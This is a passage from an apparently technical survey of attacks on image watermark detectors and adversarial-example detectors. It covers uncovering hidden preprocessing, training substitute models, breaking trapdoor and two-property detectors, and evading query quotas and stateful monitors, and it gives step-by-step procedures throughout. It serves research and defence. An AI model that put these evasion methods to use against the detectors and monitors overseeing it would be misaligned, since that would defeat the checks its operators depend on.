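The results with a proxy also depended on the design. The network that rates pictures was the most efficient guide against TrustMark and had no effect on Broken Arrows. Rebuilding patches of the picture with a neural network worked better on Broken Arrows, because the rebuilding filters out the middle frequencies. Broken Arrows was the most secure of the three against attackers who wanted to keep the PSNR at 35 dB or more, and Videoseal was more secure against those who would accept more damage. (The comparison left out cropping and rotation.)

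### Hiding only the first step

Most image classifiers shrink, crop or compress an uploaded picture before classifying it. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) attacked an image classifier using only its verdicts, with and without knowledge of this preprocessing. This comes closer than most experiments to hiding part of the type of test while leaving everything else the same.

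The table shows the average damage from HopSkipJump, one of the attacks, measured as the Euclidean distance between the original and altered pictures, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A smaller distance is better for the attacker.

| What the system does first | Attacker doesn't know | Attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Crops from 256 to 224 pixels a side | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrinks from 1,024 to 224 a side by keeping single pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
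| Shrinks from 1,024 to 224 a side by blending neighbours | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Reduces each pixel to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| Applies JPEG compression at quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compresses with a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

Most of the extra damage in the first few rows is wasted on pixels that the system discards. When the system crops a picture, changes to the border don't affect the verdict, but an attacker who doesn't know about the cropping makes them anyway. The ratio of the side lengths, 256/224, implies 14% more damage, and the measured increase was between 8% and 16% across the attacks. Similarly, a system that shrinks a picture from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side by keeping single pixels discards about 20 of every 21. An attacker who changes all of them equally does 21 times the necessary squared damage, or √21 ≈ 4.6 times the distance, which matches the ratio of 16.5 to 3.6.

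An attacker who knows how the system shrinks pictures can avoid this waste.

1. Shrink the picture to the size that the classifier uses.
2. Run an ordinary boundary search on the small picture.
3. Find the large picture closest to the original that shrinks to the result. Shrinking is a linear operation, so a formula gives the answer.

Making more queries didn't compensate for not knowing the preprocessing. In the two cases where Sitawarin and colleagues tracked the damage over time, it levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the attacker without this knowledge never did as much damage as the attacker who had it. Overall, their weakest attack with this knowledge beat their strongest attack without it.

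However, the attacker can find out what the preprocessing is.

1. Use about 40 queries to find two pictures that get different verdicts although they differ by one brightness level in one pixel.
2. Guess the preprocessing, for example "shrinks to 224 pixels by blending neighbours".
3. Alter both pictures in a way that the guessed preprocessing would completely undo, and submit them.
4. If either verdict changes, the guess is wrong. If neither does, repeat with other alterations until the chance of a coincidence is below 1%.

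The attacker can usually tell when a guess is wrong because the two pictures lie so close to the boundary that almost any change reaching the classifier will push one of them across.

Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on publicly hosted classifiers, choosing ten at random for each experiment. Finding the amount of cropping took 52 queries on average, and finding the JPEG quality took 70. Finding how a system shrinks pictures took 632 queries when the attacker considered every size from 200 to 800 pixels, and 49 when they considered only sizes that several known models use. The attacker only has to do this once and can then attack any number of pictures. In some cases, hiding the preprocessing forced an attacker who didn't account for it to damage pictures at least four times as much, but an attacker who did account for it needed only tens or hundreds of queries to find it.

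This fails if the right answer isn't on the attacker's list, but most systems use operations from a small standard set. The attacker would also usually notice the failure, because normally no guess would pass. Even a correct guess doesn't always help much. The last row of the table shows a modest gain for neural compression, and another of the attacks improved only from 78.6 to 75.8 against the same compression. When a system shrank, cropped and then JPEG-compressed its pictures, knowing all three steps reduced the damage from 283 to 154, a factor of less than two.

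Hidden preprocessing also hinders attackers who make no queries and rely on a substitute model. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) reports that such attacks do worse when the target system applies its usual preprocessing, which many earlier evaluations had left out. An attacker who doesn't know which preprocessing the system uses can reduce the problem by designing changes that survive many kinds. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) reports that this made attacks on face recognition transfer better across seven face detectors. The average PSNR barely changed, from 12.54 to 12.50 dB, though both values indicate heavy damage to the image.

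### Training a copy without knowing the defence

Mahmood and colleagues instead varied how much of the classifier's training data the attacker had. They tested nine defences against adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. Their main attack follows the same procedure against every defence.

1. Take some or all of the training pictures and submit them to the defended classifier.
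2. Train a private copy on its answers.
3. Create adversarial examples that fool the copy, using a standard method with full access to it.
4. Submit these examples to the real system.

They call this attack adaptive because the copy learns from the defence's own answers, but the attacker doesn't need to know how the defence works. They measured how much each defence raised the percentage of adversarial examples handled correctly, compared with an undefended classifier. Against an attacker with all the training data, seven of the nine defences raised it by less than 25 percentage points on each data set.

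One of the nine, The Odds are Odd, is a detector that adds random noise to several copies of a picture and checks how the classifier's internal scores respond, because they tend to respond differently when the picture is an adversarial example. Other researchers with full access to the system had already exposed flaws in this test. Mahmood and colleagues asked whether an attacker who doesn't know the type of test could still get past it by querying. The detector gained 19.3 points on CIFAR-10, averaged over attackers with different amounts of data, but only 2.32 points on Fashion-MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, then, it gave almost no protection even against attackers who knew nothing about it, so keeping the test secret could have added very little.

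The figure for CIFAR-10 may be too favourable to the detector, because the attacker threw away any training picture the detector flagged instead of learning from the flag. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the earlier version of the paper, explains that using the flags would have required a more complicated attack, and calls it an open question whether that attack would do better. The flags are the most relevant answers for someone trying to evade a detector, and this experiment only shows how well an attacker can do while ignoring them.

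Buffer Zones (BUZz) gained the most of any defence. It runs several classifiers, each of which first applies its own secret transformation to the picture, and flags the picture unless they all agree. Against attackers with all the training data, the BUZz-8 version gained 66.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 80.9 on Fashion-MNIST. It also misclassified or flagged many more ordinary pictures, which lowered its accuracy by 17 and 16 points. The secret transformations act somewhat like a key, although replacing them means retraining the classifiers. BUZz too benefits from attackers who discard flagged pictures.

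Against an attacker with 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data (500 pictures), a smaller version, BUZz-2, gained only 10.3 points. An attacker with so few pictures trains a poor copy of the classifier, and many of their adversarial examples would fail even against an undefended classifier, which leaves less room for improvement. The smaller gain therefore doesn't show that the defence works better against stronger attackers.

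Mahmood and colleagues also compared two attackers who had all the Fashion-MNIST training pictures. One could query the defence, without being told what kind it was, and trained a copy on its answers. The other could not query it and trained a copy on the original labels. Using the defence's answers raised the success rate by at least 20% against seven of the nine defences, including The Odds are Odd. The main exception was BUZz-8, possibly because it flagged so much of the training data.

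### Recognizing a watermark from what it marks

The pictures that carry a watermark can also reveal its type, as happened with two thirds of those in the hidden track of Erasing the Invisible.

The same seems to be true of text. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) considers a client who can only send prompts to a language model and read the replies, and wants to know whether the provider watermarks them and with which scheme. The paper develops statistical tests for seven variants of the three most prominent families of watermark. It finds all three families easy to detect in practice, even schemes that preserve the distribution of the model's output. Keeping the detector private doesn't prevent this, because the client queries the model that writes the text. However, each test recognizes only a known family of watermark.

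An attacker who only wants to remove a watermark may not need to recognize it. *ProxyEraseAgent* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for images. The attacker has one marked picture and a collection of public decoders for other watermarks, but no access to the detector. The system ranks these decoders by how confidently each one reads a message from the picture, compared with how confidently it reads the same picture after its own encoder has marked it. The three highest-ranked decoders stand in for the hidden one. The system tries sequences of up to four operations, such as slight warping, JPEG compression and neural reconstruction, and keeps the result that most disrupts the messages these three decoders read, within a limit on visible change.

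Yao and his co-authors tested this on 100 pictures, each marked separately with 11 neural watermarks. An attack counted as successful if the real decoder got at least 10% of the message bits wrong and the picture stayed within the limit. They varied which decoders the attacker could use, and so measured how much knowledge of the watermark helped.

| What guides the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
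| Nothing (the best single operation, applied to every picture) | 79.5% |
| Three decoders chosen at random, real one excluded | 89.0% |
| Three highest-ranked decoders, real one excluded | 94.8% |
| Three highest-ranked decoders, real one available | 99.7% |

Including the real decoder in the collection raised the success rate by only five percentage points, which supports the claim that removal doesn't require identifying the scheme. The real decoder looks more valuable if we compare failure rates, which fell from about 5% to 0.3%. Random decoders did nearly as well as ranked ones, so most of the benefit came from having any feedback from a related watermark and being able to combine operations.

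However, the definition of success is lenient for long messages. If a watermark carries 256 bits, an unmarked picture matches about half of them by chance, and a detector with a false-alarm rate of one in a million would flag a picture when about 65% match. It would still flag a picture with 10% of its bits wrong, since 90% match. The average error was 37%, so many of the attacked pictures had more wrong bits than that, but we can't tell from the success rates how many would have evaded such a detector. The average PSNR was also only 29.5 dB, which is in the range where attackers with no feedback began to succeed in Gesny and Giboulot's experiment, although the pictures here were much smaller and Yao and colleagues limited the damage by a perceptual measure instead.

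The 11 watermarks are all neural networks with public models, and many learned to survive similar distortions, so a decoder for one can plausibly guide an attack on another. An older design like Broken Arrows might respond quite differently, as it did to the proxy that worked well against TrustMark. Yao and colleagues hid which watermark was in use, but every watermark they tested belonged to a family that the attacker already had examples of.

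## Detectors built on one known property of adversarial examples

Keeping the type of test secret should matter most when a detector relies on a single property, because an attacker who learns the property can try to avoid it. Many detectors of adversarial examples work this way. Their designers run a few known attacks, look for a property that the altered images share, and build the detector to flag any input that has it. The property might be an odd statistic of the pixels, a label that changes when someone adds a little noise, or an unusual distance from the classifier's decision boundary.

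The main objection to these detectors is that their designers study altered pictures from only a handful of programs. Those pictures aren't a representative sample of the inputs that fool the classifier, any of which an attacker can use. For example, a program that stops as soon as the label flips produces pictures just across the decision boundary, where a little noise can flip the label back. Designers who see only such pictures may conclude that adversarial examples are unstable, but a program that continues past the boundary produces stable ones.

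Hendrycks and Gimpel built a detector that uses principal component analysis, which rewrites each picture as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, starting with the patterns along which the pictures vary most. Adversarial versions of the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection put much more weight on the last patterns than natural digits do. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are nearly always exactly zero in a natural MNIST picture because the digit sits in the middle. The attack had changed these pixels along with the rest, but an attacker can leave them unchanged. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, which have no such border, Carlini and Wagner could detect no difference between the weights of natural and adversarial pictures.

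### Ten detectors and three attackers

The ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner evaded came from seven papers. Three use a neural network trained to recognize adversarial examples, and three apply principal component analysis to the picture or to the classifier's inner layers. Two compare distributions. One tests whether a whole set of pictures looks natural, and the other measures how closely an input's inner features resemble those of training pictures in the same class. Of the last two, one switches off random neurons (a technique called dropout) and checks whether the classifier's answers stay the same, and the other blurs the picture before classifying it.

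For several detectors, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one function with an additional class, "adversarial", which the function returns whenever the detector would flag the input. They then ran an ordinary attack on the merged function. The table compares this attacker, who knows about the detector, with one who doesn't. Each distance is the average Euclidean distance between the original and altered pictures, and distances are comparable only within a row.

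| What the detector uses | Pictures | Unaware attacker: share flagged | Informed attacker: distance without and with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extra class for adversarial examples | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 and 2.26 |
| A separate network that looks at the picture | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 and 2.31 |
| A separate network that looks at inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 and 0.227 |
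| Stability under dropout | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 and 3.68 |
| Stability under dropout | CIFAR-10 | 95% | About 0.2 and 1.1 |

The first row gives the clearest measure of how much ignorance hurt the attacker. Few of the unaware attacker's pictures got past the detector, and the classifier labeled half of those correctly, so the attacker succeeded less than 1% of the time. The informed attacker always succeeded, and had to change the pictures only 10% more than without the detector, a difference of 0.8 dB in PSNR.

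Hiding the detector's trained weights, by contrast, added very little security. Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker, working from a substitute, succeeded 98% of the time against the same detector. The average distance was 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same attack on an undefended classifier. Both are larger than the distances in the table because this attacker didn't have the classifier's weights either. Against the detector that compares inner features with those of training pictures, an attacker with only 5% of the training data did as well as one who knew everything.

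So nearly all the protection came from the attacker not knowing the type of test, or not knowing that there was a test. The experiment can't separate these two. The unaware attacker never checks whether an altered picture gets past the detector, but an attacker who sees the verdicts would notice that their pictures were being flagged and could try stronger changes or a boundary search. The gap of about 99 percentage points in the first row is therefore an upper limit on how much protection hiding the type of test could provide against an attacker who can query.

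Hiding the test could not have protected several of the detectors, because an attacker unaware of the detector already defeated them. Carlini and Wagner judged six of the ten detectors significantly less effective than their designers had believed, even against this attacker. The test for whole sets of pictures failed to detect a set of 100 adversarial digits, or even 10,000 adversarial pictures from CIFAR-10. The detector that compares inner features rated 80% of the adversarial CIFAR-10 pictures as more natural than the originals. The two networks that learn from the picture itself had to flag 40% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures to catch 70% of attacks.

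Carlini and Wagner got these results by using a stronger attack than the designers had used, without tailoring it to any detector. The network that takes inner layers as input caught 99% of the pictures from two simple attacks but only 81% of those from the stronger one, with many false alarms. It had partly learned to recognize the simple attacks.

The dropout detector was the hardest to evade. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack failed because the detector still flagged 60% of the altered pictures. They then fixed several random choices of neurons, searched for a picture that all the resulting networks would misclassify in the same way, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 this took changes about five times as large as usual, but still too small to see. Full knowledge helped less than it did against the other detectors, because an attacker who has to fool many random versions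 of a network is in much the same position as one who doesn't know the network.

### Two properties that are meant to conflict

If one property is too easy to fake, a designer can look for two that are hard to fake together. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) builds a detector on two seemingly contradictory properties of natural images.

- A natural picture tolerates random noise. The detector adds noise and flags the picture if the classifier's probabilities change too much.
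- A natural picture is close to a decision boundary. The detector runs an attack on the picture and flags it if the attack takes too many steps to change the label.

A picture can be stable under random noise and still lie close to the decision boundary, because only a few directions lead quickly to the boundary and random noise almost never points along them. An adversarial picture just across the boundary fails the noise test. If the attacker pushes it deeper to make it stable, the detector's own attack takes longer to move it back across the boundary, so it fails the second test.

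Yu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photographs, letting the attacker change each pixel by up to a tenth of the full brightness range. The false-alarm rate was 20%. When their informed attacker evaded one test more often, it was caught more often by the other. In one setting, the noise test alone caught 58.5% of the altered pictures and the test for distance to a chosen class caught 20.5%. When the attacker took bigger steps, the noise test caught 6.6% and the distance test caught 72.4%. The combined detector caught at least 49% in every setting, while an earlier detector, Feature Squeezing, caught almost none.

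Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, suspected that the informed attacker had been weak. The attacker minimized a sum of four terms, one for fooling the classifier and three for the detector's tests, and such sums are hard to minimize because one term can outweigh the others. The code also left out a standard step that keeps every move of the attack the same size. Without that step, the attack hardly moved when the classifier was confident, because the gradient could be 100,000 times smaller than when the classifier was undecided.

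Their own attack avoids the sum altogether.

1. Run an ordinary attack for 100 steps to get a picture that the classifier confidently mislabels.
2. Consider the straight line from the original picture to this one.
3. Bisect along the line. If a point fails the noise test, go deeper; if it is too far from the boundary, move back.
4. If no point passes both tests, start again with a new adversarial picture.

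This reduced the detection rate to zero on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the classifier's accuracy to 0% and less than 1%.

A simplified model of the boundary explains why such points exist. Suppose the boundary is flat near the input and lies at a distance d. Noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel typically moves the input towards the boundary by about σ, however many pixels there are. The input therefore passes the noise test when d is at least a few times σ. It passes the other test when d is less than b, the distance the detector's attack can cover in the permitted number of steps. Natural images have to pass both tests, so the operator must leave a range of acceptable distances between a few times σ and b. An attacker who gradually moves an input from too close to the boundary to too far from it has to cross that range. Real boundaries are curved, which may be why some adversarial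 images don't work and the attacker has to start again.

Tramèr and colleagues first tried a cruder version that sampled 1,000 points on the line and checked whether any passed. They abandoned it because it was slow and sometimes missed narrow ranges. But it used only the detector's verdicts, so someone who had the classifier and could query the detector could run it without knowing what either test measured. If the type of test had been hidden, this attacker would have lost the direction signals in step 3 and needed perhaps a thousand queries per picture, with some failures.

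The original figures also understate how much the detector depended on secrecy. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, Yu and colleagues detected at least 67.8% of attacks by someone who knew the classifier but not the detector, and at least 26.4% of attacks by someone who knew both, a difference of about 41 percentage points. The later attack reduced the second figure to zero, which increases the difference to about 68 points. Testing a detector with a weak attack by someone who knows about it therefore underestimates the importance of secrecy as well as overestimating the detector's robustness.

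### Planting the property on purpose

In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) give adversarial examples a shared property to detect, whereas the usual method is to look for a property that such examples already share.

1. The operator chooses a secret pattern for each class, such as five small squares of random brightness scattered over the picture.
2. During training, the operator adds this pattern to some pictures and labels them all with that class. The classifier learns that the pattern means the class, which creates a shortcut that they call a trapdoor.
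3. The operator records the average activity of the classifier's neurons on pictures with the pattern. This is the trapdoor's signature.
4. When a new picture arrives, the detector measures the angle between its neuron activity and the signature for its predicted class, and flags the picture if the angle is small.

An attacker searching for a small change that produces a certain label should find the trapdoor first, because the operator has made this shortcut easier to find than the classifier's natural weaknesses. Six standard attacks did follow the trapdoors, and the detector caught more than 94% of the adversarial examples they produced, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

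The pattern and signature resemble a key. If an attacker obtains them, Shan and colleagues say, the operator can reset the trapdoor and the detector. But a new trapdoor requires retraining the classifier, which for two of their four tasks took 30 passes over the training data instead of the usual 20.

They also prove that an input will almost certainly receive the trapdoor's label if its neuron activity is close enough to that of a trapdoored picture. This explains why the trapdoor attracts attacks. To guarantee detection, they would also need to prove the converse, that every input that fools the classifier has activity like the trapdoor's. They acknowledge that they haven't proved this and rely on experiments with known attacks instead.

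Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, broke an early version of the trapdoor detector two and a half hours after first looking at the code. Such detectors are usually measured by AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random adversarial picture as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the trapdoor detector had scored at least 0.97 against earlier attacks. Carlini first minimized a weighted sum of two terms, one for fooling the classifier and one for similarity to the signature. He tuned the weight by hand, finding 5 too small and 10 too large, and a weight of 8 reduced the AUC to 0.46.

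He then stopped adding the terms together. If the picture already fooled the classifier, he moved it away from the signature. If not, he moved it towards a wrong label, leaving out the part of the movement that would have changed its similarity to the signature. This reduced the AUC to 0.02, so the detector scored the adversarial pictures as less suspicious than nearly all the ordinary ones. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it caught none of them.

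The attack as described uses the secret signature, but Carlini points out that someone with access to the classifier can estimate it. The attacker generates ordinary adversarial examples, which fall into the trapdoors, and averages their neuron activity. The more reliably the trapdoors catch these examples, the more accurately the attacker can estimate the signature, so it is a poor secret. Carlini gives no separate success rate for this version of the attack.

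Carlini also argues, more generally, that the detector can catch at most half of the attacks if an attacker can make two adversarial versions of a picture whose neuron activities are perpendicular and submits one of them at random. This doesn't hold for every threshold. A signature halfway between the two would be 45 degrees from each, a cosine similarity of about 0.71, so a detector with a threshold below that could catch both. But a lower threshold might also flag more ordinary pictures.

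Shan and colleagues accept that such attacks weaken the trapdoors. In the final version of the defence, they added randomness and used more layers, but Carlini didn't test these changes. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) generalised his method of separating the two movements and tried the resulting attack on a version of the trapdoor detector that ignores a random selection of neurons. The designers of the defence confirmed that the adversarial pictures got past their detector. The selection of neurons is easier to replace than the trapdoor, but evidently it didn't give enough protection.

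### Combining tests, or hiding which one is in use

Combining several weak tests leaves the attacker fewer inputs to choose from, because an input has to pass all of them, but every test also adds false alarms. Five independent tests that each flag 5% of ordinary inputs would together flag 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. To keep the total at 5%, the operator has to loosen each test until it flags only about 1%. Carlini and Wagner saw an extreme case in a detector that checks the classifier's layers one after another and rejects a picture if any check fails. Once they trained it to catch a strong attack, it rejected 92% of ordinary MNIST digits and 98% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures.

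*Ensembles of Weak Defenses Are Not Strong* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) examines such combinations, and experiments by Yu and colleagues support the claim in its title for two detectors that combine several measurements. With a false-alarm rate of 10% on CIFAR-10, Feature Squeezing caught 89.2% of attacks that weren't designed to evade it, and Artifacts caught 58.7%. Against informed attackers, their lowest detection rates were 0.8% and 0.9%. Adding tests did little to stop these attackers because the tests didn't conflict, so one picture could pass them all.

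Hiding which test is in use, for example by choosing one at random for each query, forces the attacker to prepare for every possible test. But an attacker who has the classifier may not need a list of the tests if they use a feature adversary, an attack that Tramèr and colleagues describe.

1. Choose a natural picture from the class that the altered picture should appear to belong to.
2. Alter the original picture slightly until its neuron activity at some inner layer matches that of the natural picture.

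If an attacker alters a picture so that its activations at one layer of the classifier exactly match those of a natural picture, any test that uses only that layer or later ones must give both pictures the same result, whether it measures density, stability or an angle. In practice the match is only approximate, and the attack won't necessarily fool a test that uses the raw pixels or earlier layers. Still, Tramèr and colleagues found it effective against many detectors of adversarial examples. An operator who hides the test but lets attackers obtain the classifier may therefore gain less security than expected.

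### Imitating a detector that gives no slope

The informed attacks described so far mostly follow the slope of the detector's statistic. Some designers tried to prevent this by adding steps with no useful slope, such as rounding or random changes. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) respond in *Stochastic Substitute Training* by training a smooth imitation of the defense.

1. Take the pictures to be altered and make many copies, adding random noise of different strengths.
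2. Submit the copies to the defended classifier and record its scores for each class.
3. Train an ordinary neural network to reproduce these scores.
4. Follow the slope of the imitation to create an adversarial picture, and check each attempt against the real system.
5. If an attempt works, look for a smaller change. If it fails, allow a larger one.

The noisy copies show how the scores change around the pictures the attacker cares about. The imitation only needs to be accurate near those pictures, so it is much easier to train than a full substitute. In one demonstration, Hashemi and his co-authors made 2,100 copies of each of 100 MNIST digits, which would take 210,000 queries to a remote system.

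To evade a detector, an attacker has to know that it is present and include its output in the search, whereas attacks on classifiers that were merely designed to be harder to fool needed no knowledge of the defence. Hashemi and colleagues report bypassing two detectors, SafetyNet and Defense-GAN, on MNIST without access to the parameters of either. However, their attacker sees the classifier's scores as well as the detector's output. Returning only a verdict blocks this version of the attack, but it doesn't stop an attacker from using a substitute model trained on verdicts alone.

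### Why reliable detection implies reliable classification

Florian Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) as Hard as Classifying Them*, showed that someone with a detector robust against all changes up to a distance ε could in principle use it to build a classifier robust up to ε/2. Detection and classification are therefore closer in difficulty than they seem, even though a detector doesn't have to find the right label.

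Suppose that a detector passes a natural picture x, that the classifier labels x correctly, and that the detector flags every picture within ε of x that the classifier labels differently. The new classifier handles an input z as follows.

1. Search all the pictures within ε/2 of z for one that the detector passes.
2. Return the old classifier's label for that picture.

If z is an altered version of x within ε/2 of it, the search must find a picture that the detector passes, because x itself is in range. This picture is at most ε/2 from z, and z is at most ε/2 from x, so the picture is at most ε from x. Since the detector passed it, its label must be correct.

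The search is far too slow to turn a good detector into a useful classifier. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 brightness values, and if each can change by up to four levels in either direction, there are 9^3,072 pictures to check. But the proof is still useful for checking claims of easy detection. If a detector caught 94% of all possible attacks within ε, with 5% false alarms, then a classifier that needed no detector would be right, even after the worst change within ε/2, on at least 89% of the pictures that the original classifier labels correctly. Researchers have spent years trying to build robust classifiers, with limited success. A designer who claims such a detection rate against all attackers implicitly claims to have solved much of that problem too, and should have equally strong evidence.

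The theorem concerns whether undetected adversarial examples exist, which doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. It doesn't rule out a benefit from hiding the test, because a detector that misses many adversarial examples could still offer some protection if attackers can't find them. But a designer who relies on secrecy has to show that finding these examples is difficult, for instance by measuring how many queries it takes, and a high detection rate against existing attacks doesn't show that.

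### Recent detectors

By 2020, most designers were testing their defences against attackers who knew about them. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all 13 of the recent defences they examined, nearly all of which had passed such a test. Most of these tests had used an attack that didn't suit the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) reported much the same about published defences for language models.

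Detectors are still normally tested against informed attackers. *GraphRectify* (2026) transfers a detector from one neural network to another and tests it with attacks that target the classifier and the detector together. *USAD* (2026), a detector that compares statistics of sets of pictures, gives the attacker full access to the classifier and the detector. Its attack subtracts the detection statistic from the attacker's score for fooling the classifier, with no adjustable weight between them. Carlini's experience with the trapdoors suggests that omitting the weight may make the attack weaker than it could be.

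*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested four existing types of detector by attacking the statistic each one relies on. One uses the classifier's confidence in its top answer, another uses a quantity computed from all the classifier's scores, and the other two use patterns of neuron activity. On three image datasets, between 97% and 100% of the adversarial examples evaded detection. Knowing a detector's statistic was enough to evade it almost every time, even though the four statistics differ a great deal.

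Their own detector did considerably better. It uses a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier and is trained to correctly label adversarial examples designed to fool both networks. The detector flags a picture when the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's answer. When each pixel could change by up to 8 brightness levels, between 51% and 57% of adversarial examples got past the detector, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

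Vashagh and Razavi-Far also built a known property into their detector. During training, they used patterns of neuron activity to make the adversarial examples resemble natural pictures of the target class. When they left these patterns out, the detector caught slightly more attacks. On CIFAR-10, the share that got through fell from 57% to 51%. When they instead left out the training on adversarial examples, nearly all attacks got through. So the detector's strength came from a second classifier that was harder to fool. This fits Tramèr's theorem, and the modest detection rate also passes his check. If the detector caught 43% of all possible attacks on CIFAR-10, with 5.6% false alarms, the theorem would imply a classifier that was right on about 37% of pictures after changes of up to 4 levels. Tramèr and colleagues report that adversarial training of a similar network achieves over 40% even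 with changes of up to 8 levels.

Even this detection rate may be an overestimate, because each attack in the experiment aimed at one chosen wrong label. An attacker who would accept any wrong label can try all nine and keep the best result. Tramèr and colleagues did this to an earlier defence that used a separate, adversarially trained detector for each class. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%.

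The verifier did much worse when Vashagh and Razavi-Far limited the total Euclidean distance to 3.0 instead of limiting the change to each pixel. About 95% of attacks got through on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of house numbers, but only 38% on STL-10, which has larger pictures. The size of the limit may be part of the explanation. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 levels gives a distance of (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.7, so a limit of 3.0 allows much larger changes than the verifier had trained on. The same calculation gives 5.2 for an STL-10 picture at its usual size of 96 by 96 pixels, so a limit of 3.0 is comparatively strict there.

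## Limiting and watching the queries

An operator can also control access to the test without changing it. Attacks on a hidden detector need from dozens to millions of queries, so the operator can limit queries, reveal less in each answer, delay answers, or close the accounts of people whose queries look like an attack. These measures work the same way whether the type of test is secret or public.

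### Quotas, shorter answers and delays

A quota works if it is well below the number of queries an attack needs but high enough for honest users. The BOWS organizers could limit entrants to 40 calls a day, but a commercial service may have customers with millions of pictures. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) reports that Google's image-recognition service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute and charged $1.50 per thousand. At those rates, the full boundary search of 3.7 million queries would take about 34 hours and cost about $5,500, while the shorter one of 57,000 queries would take about half an hour and cost $86. A web page where people check single pictures for a watermark can set a much lower quota.

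Returning a verdict instead of a score makes each query less useful to an attacker, but the attacker can partly reconstruct the score. The label-only version of the NES attack submits 50 random neighbours of a picture and estimates the score from the share that get each label, so each estimate takes 50 queries. In Chen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, label-only NES needed 325,200 queries per picture on average, while the Boundary attack, which moves along the decision boundary without estimating scores, needed 14,720. The operator's gain from withholding scores therefore depends on the best attack that works without them.

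Delaying the answers slows an attacker down, but the attacker can limit the effect by submitting queries in batches. Each step of a bisection depends on the previous answer, but bisections in different directions don't depend on each other. An attacker who measures 4,096 directions can submit one query for each, wait for the verdicts and then submit the next batch. This takes 14 rounds, or two weeks if the operator releases verdicts once a day. Honest users have to wait too, which might be acceptable for checking new apps but not for filtering e-mail.

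### When a flagged query costs more

Counting queries gives each one equal weight. This is reasonable for a watermark checking page, where a positive verdict has no consequences. But if an attacker can lose an account after a few flagged submissions, they have to limit flagged queries and can send more of the others.

Bisection is poorly suited to avoiding flags, because about half of its queries land on the flagged side. Fourteen steps distinguish 2¹⁴ = 16,384 positions of the boundary and produce seven flags on average. Approaching the boundary in small steps from the unflagged side produces only one flag but can take 16,383 queries.

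There are compromises between these two methods. With q queries and at most k flags, the number of positions an attacker can distinguish is the number of possible sequences of verdicts with no more than k flags:

C(q, 0) + C(q, 1) + … + C(q, k),

where C(q, i) is the number of ways to choose i queries out of q. For 16,384 positions, an attacker who accepts two flags needs 181 queries, and one who accepts three needs 47. Measuring 4,096 directions with at most three flags each would take about 193,000 queries instead of 57,000 and produce at most 12,288 flags instead of about 28,700. Even with one flag per direction, the attacker would collect 4,096. A rule that closes an account after a few flags is therefore a serious obstacle to mapping the boundary, provided that new accounts are expensive and the detector rarely flags honest users.

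### Watching for queries near the boundary

An operator can also look for signs of an attack in the queries. Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues, in *Smart Detection of Line-Search Oracle Attacks* (2016), call a program that does this a metadetector. It leaves the watermark detector unchanged and runs a separate test on a batch of recent queries. They discuss two kinds of metadetector.

One kind of monitoring looks for queries crowded near the decision boundary. If 1% of ordinary pictures have a statistic within a narrow band around the threshold, the chance that at least ten of 14 independent honest queries fall in that band is about 10⁻¹⁷. A batch like that therefore almost certainly comes from an attacker.

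The other kind checks whether queries lie along a line. During a bisection, every query is a mixture of the same two pictures, one flagged and one not. The metadetector computes the covariance between each pair of queries, which measures how much their pixel values vary together. Tondi and colleagues model honest queries as independent, with covariances close to zero, while mixtures of the same two pictures have large covariances.

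An attacker who knows about the metadetector can hide the useful queries among decoys that imitate honest use. Tondi and colleagues designed their version for this situation and report that it reliably detects attacks even when very few queries in a batch belong to the line search. It also applies to batches from several users, so the operator doesn't need to know who sent which query.

Because a metadetector examines the pattern of queries, it can work with many types of primary detector, including machine-learning classifiers. Quiring, Arp and Rieck used countermeasures from watermarking to limit attacks that copy machine-learning models, and used techniques for hardening classifiers to fend off oracle attacks on watermarks.

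### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Chen and colleagues introduced stateful detection to defend against the search for adversarial examples. Their monitor stores each account's recent queries and handles each new query as follows.

1. A neural network called the encoder turns the picture into a list of 256 numbers.
2. The monitor finds the 50 stored queries with the most similar lists and averages their distances from the new one.
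3. If the average is below a threshold, the monitor flags the query as part of an attack, and the operator closes the account.

The encoder is there because two pictures that look alike, such as a picture and a slightly rotated copy, can be far apart in pixel values. Chen and colleagues train it to minimize

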